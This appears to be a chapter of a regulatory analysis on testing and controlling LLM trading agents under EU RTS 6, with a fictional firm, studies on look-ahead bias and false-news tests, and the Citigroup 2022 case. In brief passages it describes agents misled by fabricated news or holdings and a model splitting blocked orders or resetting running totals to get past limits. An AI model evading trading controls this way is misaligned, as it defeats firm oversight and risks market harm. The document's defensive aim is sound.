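Besides the change record, RTS 6 requires a new sign-off for a "substantial update" and a new conformance test for a "material update". For any proposed material change to the production environment, Article 11 requires an advance review whose depth matches the size of the change. The firm must also tell the responsible traders, compliance and risk management about any change in what its systems do.

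None of these articles defines "material" or "substantial". ESMA treats the two terms as equivalent and applies them to any change that could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how much risk it carries or whether it complies with the rules. It expects a new test after each one and lists six kinds of change for which firms should consider retesting:

- decision rules, such as how the algorithm sets price or quantity;
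- execution behaviour, such as order types or the way it splits orders;
- scope, such as new instruments or venues;
- risk controls, including thresholds and the kill switch;
- external dependencies, such as data feeds and outside providers;
- adaptive capabilities, including retrained machine learning components.

Almost any change to an agent could affect its behaviour, since even a new comma in the prompt changes the model's input. A firm could sensibly review every change, test the small ones briefly and run the full test suite only for changes that affect decisions or limits. Applying the definition literally would mean running the full suite even after correcting a typo. Most of the ten firms in the FCA's review had a documented definition of a material change, and some also looked for material changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor. A firm could automate part of that check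 by using code to compare the agent's current prompt with the approved text each morning.

Article 11 fits less well when nobody proposes the change, such as when the vendor updates the model without asking or the agent adds to its own notes. Article 5 still requires a method that prevents unintended behaviour, so a firm whose agent misbehaved after such a change would have a poor defence if it argued that the change was never "proposed". The European Commission's definition of a production environment in Article 7 also includes "dependent databases", a description that fits a store of notes the agent consults before trading well.

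### Updates by the model vendor

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine model vendors disclose changes to models they have already released. All nine used dated or otherwise versioned names. Five documented how to request one fixed version (pinning), and only two published a central list of the version each general name currently referred to. The model behind a general name can change greatly while the name stays the same. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several model versions.

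Even when the model version is pinned, the vendor may still change a safety filter or the way it routes requests. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine vendors they studied published enough for an outsider to verify that it was serving the same model it had evaluated for safety. They looked only at public information and ordinary access, so a large customer may be able to get stronger assurances by contract.

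An unannounced model update can do a lot of damage. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an older study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. An agent's tool requests also have to follow an exact format, so a similar change could stop it from trading or garble its orders. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends blocking a new version until it passes the customer's own tests. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter and would suspend and revalidate the agent whenever the vendor releases a new model version.

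The firm doesn't need to suspend the agent if it has pinned the old version, which can keep trading while the firm tests the new one. Without pinning, the firm should stop the agent as soon as it learns of an update, because the update may already have replaced the tested model.

The firm may also have to detect the update on its own. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that regularly sends the same short request, asks for one token, and checks whether the probabilities for that token have shifted. The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for over four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were widespread. But they usually could not confirm what had changed, so their count may include false alarms. They estimated that the method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. It works only if the vendor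 reveals the probabilities, and an alarm does not show whether the agent trades worse. The fictional firm could use the method between the daily tests it promised in its self-assessment.

### Five changes to the fictional firm's agent

| Event | Retest? | Why, and how much |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the hosted model | Yes, in full | Every decision depends on the model. Test the new version before it trades, or suspend the agent if the vendor has already replaced the old one. |
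| One sentence of the prompt changes | Yes | The prompt contains the decision rules. Run the full suite if the meaning changes and a short comparison if someone corrects a typing error. |
| Memory gains a month of notes | Yes, if the agent keeps them | Each note is small, but together they may change what the agent buys. Test with the accumulated notes. |
| The firm connects a new data tool | Yes | The tool adds evidence and new ways to fail. Include cases where it returns nothing, old data or false data. |
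| The agent trades on a new venue | Yes, mainly the connection and market behaviour | Articles 5 and 6 require testing adapted to the venue and a conformance test. Most results on reading the news remain useful. |

Five changes in the table require a retest, but the work ranges from an hour's comparison to a complete repeat of the original tests. A busy desk is most likely to skip the retest in the second row. A trader who adds "do not miss large contract wins" to the agent's instructions may intend only to make the agent faster, but the agent may start buying on rumours.

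The new venue is the most familiar case. Many firms in the FCA's review put an existing algorithm through the same review and approval for a new market as they would a newly developed algorithm, even if it had run elsewhere for years. The fictional firm would also have to raise its launch limit of one venue and certify its testing to the new venue.

Several changes may be needed at once. If the vendor retires the old model, for example, the new one may need a different prompt. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls changing the model and prompt together the riskiest kind of change and recommends testing each separately first. If the firm tests the new model with the old prompt and then with the new prompt, it can tell whether the model or the prompt caused a problem.

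### Small changes that add up

ESMA warns twice that a series of minor recalibrations can accumulate into an untested material change, once for algorithms in general and once for AI. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple way to measure this. The firm runs two versions of the agent on a fixed set of cases and calculates the share whose outcome differs:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

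Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does in case $x$, for example buy or wait. A difference between versions may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies cases for the firm to inspect. It also doesn't count changes within an outcome, such as buying 5,000 shares instead of 500, unless the firm treats those as separate outcomes.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a gradual shift. If ten prompt edits each change the outcome in 1 percent of cases, all ten pass a limit of 2 percent, but the final version may differ from the certified one in up to 10 percent of cases. The firm should also compare each new version with the certified version.

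Comparing an edited agent with the certified version also has to allow for the agent's ordinary variation. Suppose an unchanged agent chooses between two actions in every case and makes its usual choice 95 percent of the time. Two runs will then differ in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent of cases on average, so a 10 percent difference after an edit would be almost no evidence that the edit changed the agent's behavior. The firm first needs to measure how much repeated runs of the certified version differ, and then repeat each case often enough to detect a smaller shift.

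### Resetting memory or testing its growth

The fictional firm has two defensible ways to manage the agent's notes. The first is to delete them at the end of each day and restore the tested starting notes. A false "outlook positive" note from Monday then cannot influence an order on Wednesday, and every trading day begins with the configuration the head of risk approved. The tests still need to include a full day's notes, because the agent adds to them between resets.

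The drawback is that the agent forgets useful things. If the feed resends Monday's contract story on Tuesday morning, the agent may treat it as new and buy again. The firm can prevent much of this by having ordinary code give the agent the number of shares already bought, the orders still open, the stories it has acted on and any stories the news agency has withdrawn. The agent would still lose less structured lessons, such as one source's tendency to exaggerate.

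The other option is to keep the notes and treat their growth as a change. New notes go into a separate store that the trading agent cannot read. Once a month, the firm tests the agent with the new notes, and the head of risk decides whether to admit them. This preserves what the agent has learned, but some notes reach it a month late, and someone has to review them. At 20 notes a day, a month with 21 trading days produces 420 notes. If the firm tests them all together, it may not be able to tell which note caused a bad result.

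If the agent used new notes immediately and was tested once a month, it would spend most of the month trading in an untested configuration. This would take less work, but it is very close to the accumulation ESMA warns about.

For a single purchase of 40,000 shares, the daily reset is better because the agent needs little long-term knowledge and code can supply most of it. An agent that manages a portfolio for years would lose more with each reset, so the monthly review could be worthwhile.

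## Testing an agent before deployment

However the fictional firm manages the agent's notes, it has to test the complete configuration before the head of risk can approve it. Most of the tests in RTS 6 are done away from the market. The firm isolates the agent, runs it on past and stressed markets, and checks that its systems can handle unusually heavy traffic. The agent trades with real money only after these tests, at first within narrow limits.

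### Keeping the test away from live systems

Article 7 of RTS 6 requires a firm to test in an environment that it uses only for testing and development and keeps separate from its live systems. The requirement covers three of Article 5's four standards: the absence of unintended behaviour, compliance with RTS 6, and orderly behaviour in stressed markets. It leaves out compliance with the venue's rules and systems, presumably because the firm checks that through conformance testing with the venue.

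The clock-based algorithm can do damage only through its connection to the market, but the agent has several connections that can do damage. A programmer who copies the agent into a test environment may redirect the order tool but forget the others. Suppose a tester invents a story that the company has lost its contract, and the test agent saves "outlook negative" in a database that the live agent also reads. The live agent may then stop buying because of an event that never happened. The firm therefore needs a test version of every tool, with passwords that the live systems reject, so that any request sent to a live system by mistake fails.

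Some agents also write and run their own code. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, checked the published code of seven academic trading agents and found that two ran model-written code directly on the host computer without isolating it. If that computer can reach the firm's live systems, the model-written code can reach them too.

A hosted model is harder to separate, because the test agent and the live agent usually call the same vendor's servers. The more sensible reading of Article 7 is that the firm must separate anything through which one agent could affect the other, though a literal reading might require separate servers, since the article's definition of a production environment includes software and hardware that traders use. A standard model call keeps nothing for the next call, so under the first reading the firm mainly has to separate the stored notes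 and the vendor account. Vendors' rate limits cap the requests and tokens an account may use per minute, so a large test on a shared account could leave the live agent without replies.

The test agent must still use the model exactly as the live agent will. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) ran the same model at two levels of numerical precision, and the measured influence of a date on its market forecasts was 19.3 percentage points at one and 5.6 at the other, although the margins of error overlapped. Batch processing, which vendors often discount, also cut off long replies far more often than the direct service did. Several recent models came with web search or other tools switched on by default. Web search is the most serious of these differences in a historical test, because the agent could look up what happened next.

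### Historical simulation and look-ahead bias

In a historical simulation, or backtest, the firm feeds an algorithm old prices and news in their original order and records what it would have traded. On a simulated Monday in 2021, the clock-based algorithm has no information about Tuesday, but a language model might, because its training text probably includes later articles about both days. A backtest has look-ahead bias if the algorithm's decisions use information that nobody had at the time.

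Researchers often measure the effect with the Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's return with its risk:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{E[R] - R_f}{\sigma_R}$$

$E[R]$ is the average return, $R_f$ is the return on a safe investment such as short-term government debt, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how much they fluctuate. If a strategy earns an average of 12 percent a year with a standard deviation of 18 percent, and the safe return is 3 percent, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5.

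*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published agent designs on GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023. Each agent traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the middle two quarters of 2021 and again in the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose 13.79 percent in the first period and 13.35 percent in the second, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower in the second. In another test, the researchers altered the prices, company figures and events that the agents received, and 69 to 82 percent of the predictions stayed the same.

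Neither result proves that the model remembered the past. The designers may have tuned their agents to older markets, two half-years are a small sample, and some of the altered inputs may not have justified a different prediction. But a separate quiz makes memory a likely explanation. Three models answered 2,000 questions about share prices, trends and events between January 2022 and June 2023, and averaged 85 to 93 percent depending on the type of question.

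Jia tested newer models and isolated the cause better. The experiment gave 15 models from seven vendors monthly summaries of US economic data, with the true date, a false date or no date, and asked for market forecasts. Jia compared how much more pessimistic the forecasts were for months of crisis, such as late 2008, than for three calm years. Showing the date significantly widened this gap in all six models of the 2026 generation, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure. The economic data were otherwise the same, so the difference must come from what the models associate with the date. In the affected models, the pessimism also tended to follow a false date. This shows knowledge of the period, though not necessarily memory of the exact outcome, and that knowledge is enough to make a backtest unreliable.

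Backtests can also overstate an agent's performance for other reasons. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed or left the exchange, and data-snooping bias, which arises when researchers try many strategies on the same data until one looks good. Their test framework, FINSABER, reduces both by using historical members of the S&P 500 index over two decades, including companies that later disappeared. When companies were picked at random, buying and holding their shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.315, compared with 0.094 and −0.253 for the two agents tested. FINSABER does not remove look-ahead bias, but that bias should have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing. However, the agents ran on older models such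 as GPT-4o.

A model that has memorised past events can also pass a test of its behaviour that it would otherwise fail, so the problem matters even though RTS 6 does not require an algorithm to make money. In 2013, hackers posted a false report about Barack Obama from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and share prices briefly fell. Wang and Saxena showed the report to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which sold in 28 percent of cases. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", the model sold in 96 percent of cases. A firm that tested its agent only on the original report would have concluded that the agent was good at detecting hoaxes.

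### Remedies for look-ahead bias

The cleanest remedy is to test only on events after the model's training text ended. Vendors often publish this cutoff date, and Jia checked such dates by asking models about market outcomes month by month. Of the seven models with an official date and a measurable cutoff, five stopped recalling outcomes three to eight months before the official date, one stopped on it, and one stopped a month after. A firm that starts its test a few months after the official date is probably safe, at least if its task resembles Jia's. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had published no date for the models tested, so a firm using one of those models would have to measure the cutoff. A full audit of a mid-priced model cost between $19 and $30. *FinCutBench* (2026) provides a continually updated measurement of where models' financial knowledge ends.

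However, the clean period after a model's training cutoff is short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* cites a recommendation of at least three years of data for strategies that trade daily. A model with a cutoff eleven months ago has only eleven months of clean data, and the firm may replace it before three years have passed. Each new model also tends to have a later cutoff, which shortens the test period again. The firm has to choose between a long test that may include data the model was trained on and a short test that covers few market conditions.

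Hiding names and dates is a weaker remedy. Models can reconstruct masked company names and dates from small clues, according to research that Ren and colleagues review. Masking can also change the behaviour being tested. In one study they describe, GPT-3.5 produced better returns from headlines without company names, apparently because its general knowledge of the companies interfered with its analysis. For the fictional firm, hiding dates would also make one important test impossible, because an agent that sees no dates cannot recognise a month-old story that the feed has sent again.

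A firm cannot rely on telling the model to forget what happened after the test period. In another study covered by Ren and colleagues, a model named COVID-19 as a risk when it read companies' earnings calls from 2019, and instructions to ignore later knowledge did not help. The firm also cannot rely on asking the model what it knows and excluding those facts from the test. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) examines that safeguard and finds that models largely cannot identify what they know.

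Researchers have also trained models only on text published before a chosen date. In *DatedGPT* (2026), a portfolio based on the models' judgments of headlines had a Sharpe ratio of 3.65 when the headlines came from before the models' cutoff, and 3.20 when the models had no later knowledge. The difference is much smaller than in *Profit Mirage*, so the size of the bias seems to depend on the task. Testing with such a model can help a firm find out whether a strategy has any merit, but it cannot certify the agent, because the firm plans to use a different model.

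The most practical way to supplement a short clean period is to test the agent on altered news stories. For example, the firm can change a real story about a new contract to say the contract was cancelled, then check whether the agent stops buying. The agent can't rely on remembering the outcome, because the altered event never took place. Altered stories are less realistic and may not match the surrounding prices, but they directly test whether the agent responds to what it reads.

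### How many runs are enough

Because the agent's decisions vary, the firm has to decide how many times to repeat each test. ESMA expects more extensive testing from firms with highly complex algorithmic trading but does not specify a number of runs. Basic statistics can help the firm choose one.

Suppose the agent violates a rule, such as never buying on a withdrawn story, with probability $p$ in each run. The chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

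$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Independent runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 30 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer. Thirty clean runs are consistent with an agent that breaks the rule nearly once in ten decisions, though they may look thorough to someone used to testing conventional code. Even at a rate of 1 percent, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a year would break the rule about ten times. The bound is higher if the test finds violations. Two violations in 1,000 runs give an observed rate of 0.2 percent and an upper bound of about 0.6 percent.

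A small sample can also distort anything the firm builds on it. Wang and Saxena recorded nine answers from each model in each market situation and used them to program hundreds of agents in a simulated market. When they redrew the nine answers at random, the share of simulations in which one model's agents turned a large sale into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on the same market path are not independent. If the firm simulates one trading day 3,000 times, every run has the same prices and news. The test measures how consistently the agent handles that day and provides almost no evidence about other days. An agent that always mishandles profit warnings would pass all 3,000 runs if no company issued one that day.

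Testing 100 different stories 30 times each is better, but it does not amount to 3,000 independent runs either. Statisticians approximate the effective number with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of runs, $m$ is the number of runs per story, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same story. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 194, and the upper bound is 1.5 percent instead of 0.1. If the agent always treats the same story the same way, the correlation is 1, the effective number is 100, and the bound is 3 percent. A test without violations gives the firm no way to estimate the correlation, so it should assume a high one. It also has to restore the starting notes before each run. Otherwise, one run can influence the next.

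The computing cost is modest. Jia paid about $2.80 per million tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5, so 3,000 runs of 60,000 tokens each would cost about $500. A stronger model could cost several times as much, which is still small compared with an €800,000 purchase. Finding 3,000 different stories from after the model's cutoff is much harder. A sensible firm would collect more stories before adding more runs of each.

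### Corrupted inputs

RTS 6 does not list a test that feeds an agent false information, but Article 5's ban on unintended behaviour gives the firm good reason to run one. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), the study mentioned earlier, altered one component of an agent at a time. It had two kinds of agent trade about 100 US stocks using one month of past prices. One kind chose its own tools and next steps, and the other followed a fixed sequence of steps.

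Genuine news raised the free-form agent's return from 7.81 to 11.59 percent, and false news reduced it to 5.26 percent. The fixed-sequence agent earned 5.83 percent on false news and took much less risk. But when the researchers falsified the record of its holdings, the fixed-sequence agent lost 61 percent. It kept selling shares it no longer owned, which built up a large bet against a rising market.

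The same kind of corruption raised the free-form agent's return from 7.81 to 9.83 percent. The false record showed that the agent did not own a particular share, so the agent kept buying more of it, and the price happened to rise. A test that measured only profit would have counted this failure as an improvement. One month of trading without fees is too little to estimate how much money such faults would cost, but it is enough to show that testers should check positions and orders as well as returns.

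The fictional firm can run a similar test. The tester gives the agent a false record showing that it has bought nothing, when it already holds 35,000 shares. The model will probably generate more buy orders, which is a reasonable response to that record. The firm's code, which counts purchases from the venue's confirmations, must block any order that would take the total above 40,000.

A false story is harder to catch because the resulting order can be perfectly normal. Wang and Saxena gave three models a position of 300 shares and, in half the cases, an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of the cases with the report, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. They nearly always sold the whole position. The models had to answer at once and had no tool for checking the report, so the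 test was somewhat unfair. An agent with a search tool might do better, and the firm should test whether it uses the tool.

The models behaved differently. Luna nearly always held its shares when shown the false report from the Associated Press (without Obama's name) and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and most of its replies included a request for confirmation. But all three models sold everything after reading a fake press release from 2000 that was distributed by a commercial news wire. A test set therefore needs false stories from trusted sources as well as anonymous rumours. It also needs false good news, because the fictional firm's agent only buys.

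Small changes to genuine news can do damage too. *Adversarial News*, a study that Ren and colleagues review, found that manipulating headlines on a single day, in ways a human reader could easily miss, cut a trading system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. The firm can test for this by comparing the agent's decisions on a clean story and on a slightly altered copy. If the decisions differ, the firm should probably clean up the text before the model reads it.

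### Stressed markets

To check Article 5's standard for stressed markets, a tester simulates sudden price falls, trading halts, missing data and a shortage of buyers or sellers. The tester can read the clock-based algorithm's code to see what should happen in each case. An agent's response to a falling price is usually not written down anywhere, so the firm has to measure it.

Wang and Saxena found large differences between models that received the same instructions. Without a headline, Luna never traded, however the price moved. If its position was already losing money, DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent fall. If it had only just acquired its shares, Gemini bought in up to 67 percent of cases after a fall. A firm that changes the model may therefore change how its agent behaves in a crash, even if the new model reads ordinary news just as well.

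FINSABER also compared the two agents across market conditions. In bear years, when the S&P 500 fell by at least 20 percent, their average Sharpe ratios were −0.38 and −0.97, compared with −0.28 for buying and holding. But only 2008 appears to meet this definition in the main test period, so the result is weak evidence that LLM agents in general take excessive risks in a falling market. It is still a reason to test for this.

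An LLM agent can reply so slowly that the price changes before it requests an order, a problem that fast conventional algorithms rarely have. Wang and Saxena measured about 240 seconds per decision for one popular agent design, in which several models act as analysts and traders. Suppose the fictional firm's agent reads about the contract when the share costs €20.00, and the price falls to €19.00 by the time it requests an order. The limit price keeps the firm from paying more than €20.00, but the fall may mean that other traders have learned that the story is false. The firm's code should discard a request if it is too old or if the price has moved too far. The tester can check this by delaying the agent's replies.

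Trading halts need a similar test. If the code reports only "order rejected", the model may try again, perhaps many times. The tester should check how the agent responds when the message explains that trading has stopped, and when trading resumes.

Prices in a recorded market do not respond to test orders, which limits its use for testing any algorithm. In a real market with few sellers, an agent that buys 5,000 shares on good news could push the price up, and it might then read the rise as confirmation of the news and buy more. A simulated market can reproduce that loop, but the result then depends on the programmer's assumptions about how other traders respond.

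### Capacity at twice the peak

Under Article 10, a firm's systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. ESMA considers message volume relatively simple to test. It recognises that the full cycle, from generating an order to processing the completed trade, is harder to test, and accepts a "reasonable level of assurance" for that test.

The fictional firm's agent sends at most a handful of orders a day, so doubling its order messages proves almost nothing. The bottleneck is the model's capacity to process news. Suppose that in the busiest minute of the past six months, the news feed delivered ten items about the company, and that each item requires three model calls of 20,000 tokens. The agent needs 600,000 tokens in that minute, and 1.2 million at twice the peak. If the vendor's rate limit is one million tokens a minute, the agent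 can handle the original peak, but when the load doubles, about three of the twenty items have to wait, and one of them might be the withdrawal of the story that is prompting the agent to buy.

Article 10 refers to messages and trades but does not mention model calls. Under a narrow reading, a firm could comply by sending prepared orders through its systems with the model disconnected. ESMA's description of the full cycle supports a stricter test with the model connected, because the agent generates its orders by calling the model. A new agent has no six-month record, but the firm can count how many stories its news feed delivered in the busiest minutes.

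A successful test on a quiet evening may not show how the agent will perform during major news, when many of the vendor's customers use the same servers at once. The firm cannot reproduce that traffic, but it can test how its own code handles refused requests, late replies and missing replies. In one of Jia's tests, a model used its whole allowance of 16,384 tokens on reasoning and gave no answer for 256 of 258 dates. The safe response to a missing answer is normally not to trade.

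Delays can also cause duplicate orders. If the venue's confirmation arrives late, the agent may treat its order for 5,000 shares as failed and request it again. The tester should hold back a confirmation and check that only one order leaves the firm. Giving each request a unique number lets ordinary code reject a repeat.

### Weighing the results before sign-off

The head of risk now has test results that vary widely in value. Some come from tests that work the same way for an agent as for conventional code. The value of others depends on how many times the firm repeated the tests, and a few could make the agent look safer than it is.

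| Test | How far to trust a pass | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order limits and conformance with the venue | As for any algorithm | Ordinary code handles the orders, and the same order gives the same result |
| Capacity for order messages | As for any algorithm, but it covers little | The model, not the order traffic, is the likely bottleneck |
| Intended behaviour on new or altered stories | Only with many stories and repeated runs | The agent's decisions vary |
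| Corrupted inputs | Only with many stories and repeated runs | One correct response may be luck |
| Stressed markets | Only with repeated runs and delayed replies | The response to falling prices differs between models |
| Backtest from before the training cutoff | Very little | The model may know what happened |
| Replay of a famous hoax or crash | Very little | The model may recognise the event |
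| Capacity with the model disconnected | Very little | It omits the slowest part of the system |

The three tests in the last rows are still useful when an agent fails them. An agent that loses money or falls for a hoax even though it may already know the outcome will probably do no better on events it has never seen. The firm can therefore use old data to reject agents first, and save the scarce recent data for those that pass.

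A careful sign-off would also record what the tests did not cover. For example, if the clean period contained no sharp market fall, all the evidence on stressed markets comes from simulations. Tests for signs of market abuse need their own scenarios.

### A limited live pilot

Article 8 requires launch limits, but they don't have to be low, and a trial period is optional. The fictional firm could comply by allowing its agent the full 40,000 shares from the first day, but a lower initial limit would let it find mistakes while they cause smaller losses.

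Before risking any money, the firm can run the agent in shadow mode, where it receives live news and prices but its orders go to a simulated market. Shadow mode is the most reliable protection against look-ahead bias, since no model can have been trained on events that have not happened yet. It also shows how quickly the vendor responds on ordinary trading days. However, whether each order would have filled can only be estimated, and the agent's later decisions depend on that estimate.

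A live pilot lets the firm observe how the agent trades in a real market instead of guessing. The firm might start on one venue, with orders of at most 100 shares (€2,000) and a total of 1,000 shares (€20,000). If the agent requests 5,000 shares, the controls block the order, and the firm learns how the agent handles a refusal. Because the pilot is a deployment, the sign-off, the venue certificate and the controls must be in place before the first order. The pilot also cannot replace the earlier tests, which Article 7 requires the firm to run in a separate environment.

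The pilot produces little statistical evidence. Twenty trading days with ten decisions a day give 200 decisions. If none of them breaks a rule, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. That bound is too optimistic because all 200 decisions come from one month in one market. It is also hard to predict from orders of 100 shares how an order of 5,000 would move the price. The pilot is more useful for finding problems that the simulation left out, such as confirmations that arrive in an unexpected order or a news feed that delivers corrections late.

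The firm should decide in advance what would end the pilot and what would allow larger orders. It could move to 1,000 shares per order after a month without violations, and to 5,000 after a second such month. If the vendor replaces the model during the pilot, the count of months should start again, because the earlier decisions came from a different agent.

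## Limiting orders, monitoring and shutting the agent down

The firm's pre-trade controls have to stop the bad orders that testing did not predict, both during the pilot and after it. A mistaken order of normal size and price can still pass these controls, so the firm also needs people to watch the agent and a reliable way to shut it down.

### The five pre-trade controls

Article 15 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires five kinds of control. The fictional firm might set them as follows.

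| Control | What it does | Setting for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range, both one by one and over a period | At most €20.00, and within 3 percent of the latest price |
| Maximum order value | Blocks unusually valuable orders | €100,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks unusually large orders | 5,000 shares |
| Message limit | Caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations | 30 an hour |
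| Repeated-execution throttle | Disables the strategy after a set number of runs, until a designated employee re-enables it | 12 orders a day |

The value and volume limits coincide at €20.00, where 5,000 shares cost exactly €100,000. If the firm later raised the maximum price to €21.00, the value limit would stop any order at that price for more than 4,761 shares. Eight full-size orders complete the purchase, but the throttle allows twelve because the firm may cancel some before they fill.

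ESMA expects the controls to cover every order, however small, and wants a firm that omits one of the five to justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together, with help from IT. Trading venues run their own price collars and limits on value and volume, as the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* sets out, but ESMA does not want firms to rely on these alone. A venue can recognise orders that would be too large for any member, but not those that exceed this agent's own limit of 40,000 shares.

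### Twelve acceptable orders

Suppose the code that reports past purchases to the model fails, so the model's input on every turn shows that it has bought nothing. Good news keeps arriving, and by the afternoon the agent has requested twelve orders of 5,000 shares. Each order passes all five controls in the table, but together they total 60,000 shares, or €1.2 million, which is 50% more than the firm authorised.

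ESMA anticipates this error. A firm that applies its limits only to child orders does not meet supervisory expectations. It should limit the parent order too, and check the running total of the child orders so that an algorithm stuck in a loop cannot exceed the parent. For the fictional firm, the check is

$$F + O + N \le 40{,}000$$

where $F$ is the number of shares already bought, $O$ the number in open orders and $N$ the number in the new request. After eight orders, $F + O$ is 40,000 whether or not all of them have filled. The ninth would bring the total to 45,000, so the control blocks it.

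If the eighth order has bought 3,200 shares and the agent asks to cancel the other 1,800, the firm should keep counting those 1,800 toward the agent's limit until the venue confirms the cancellation, because a seller may fill the order first. Once the venue confirms, the agent can request up to 1,800 more.

ESMA's description seems to assume that the algorithm splitting the parent order does not set its quantity, as when a portfolio manager hands an order to the clock-based algorithm. An LLM agent may decide both the quantity and how to split it. If the running total is kept for each parent order, the agent can reset it to zero by starting a new one. The firm should therefore tie the total to the share and the authorised purchase, keep it in the firm's own records instead of the agent's notes, and give the agent no tool that can change it.

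### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA's guidance requires firms to have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. A colleague's consent is not enough to get past a hard block; the firm must first review the limit thoroughly, with risk and compliance staff involved. Traders also may not split a blocked order into smaller ones. A model that receives the message "rejected: above maximum size" may well try this, since it is an obvious way to complete its task, but the cumulative check makes it harmless.

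ESMA suggests coding hard limits into the algorithm where possible. For an LLM agent, those limits have to be in the ordinary code around the model, because the model may not follow a limit in its prompt, as happened with the sliders in the second crypto fleet.

Article 15 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances. The permission must be temporary and cover only one trade. The risk function must verify it, and a designated person must authorise it. The agent should not have access to this procedure.

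For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader actively override the warning, for example by entering the order details again. This slows a person down and gives them a chance to notice a mistake. A model can repeat the details at once without reconsidering anything, so the warning should go to a human trader, and the order should expire if nobody answers. A soft limit of 4,000 shares per order would trigger on almost every order this agent sends, and staff would soon stop reading the warnings, whereas a warning when the total reaches 30,000 shares would appear only once.

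### Setting limits for an unpredictable trader

ESMA wants firms to consider the "full range" of signals their systems might act on when they calibrate their controls, and whether those signals come from deterministic or non-deterministic technology.

The clock-based algorithm only sends orders for 5,000 shares, so its range is easy to state, but the agent's range includes every order the order tool will accept. Even if no request exceeded 5,000 shares in 3,000 test runs, the firm would learn little about the largest request the model might make after a garbled price or a malicious news item. Limits based on how much the firm can afford to lose and how much the market can absorb are safer. If about 400,000 of the company's shares change hands on an average day, the whole purchase is 10 percent of a day's trading and one child order is 1.25 percent. The firm can also shrink the range by building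 an order tool that accepts only buy orders for this share with a limit price.

Under RTS 6, a firm should set its market and credit risk limits based on factors that include its experience and its reliance on outside vendors. Both are reasons to start a vendor-hosted agent on tighter limits than the clock-based algorithm.

ESMA expects firms to test the controls before deployment, after major changes to them and after any event that suggests they are not working. Firms should also count how often each control triggers. These counts are especially useful for an agent because a sudden increase may mean the vendor has changed the model, for example if the volume limit normally blocks one order a month and then blocks six in a day.

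### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer set out to sell $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what followed almost minute by minute.

The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. The order system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked one field that should have shown the basket's value. But a price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

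At 08:56, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. One soft block covered the value of the whole basket, but in place of the amount it displayed a message that the system could not find the value because market data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft blocks together. A final window showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

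| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after execution began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader noticed the error at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a fast-growing short position instead of the expected long one, and cancelled the basket at 09:10 after several attempts. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4 percent from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

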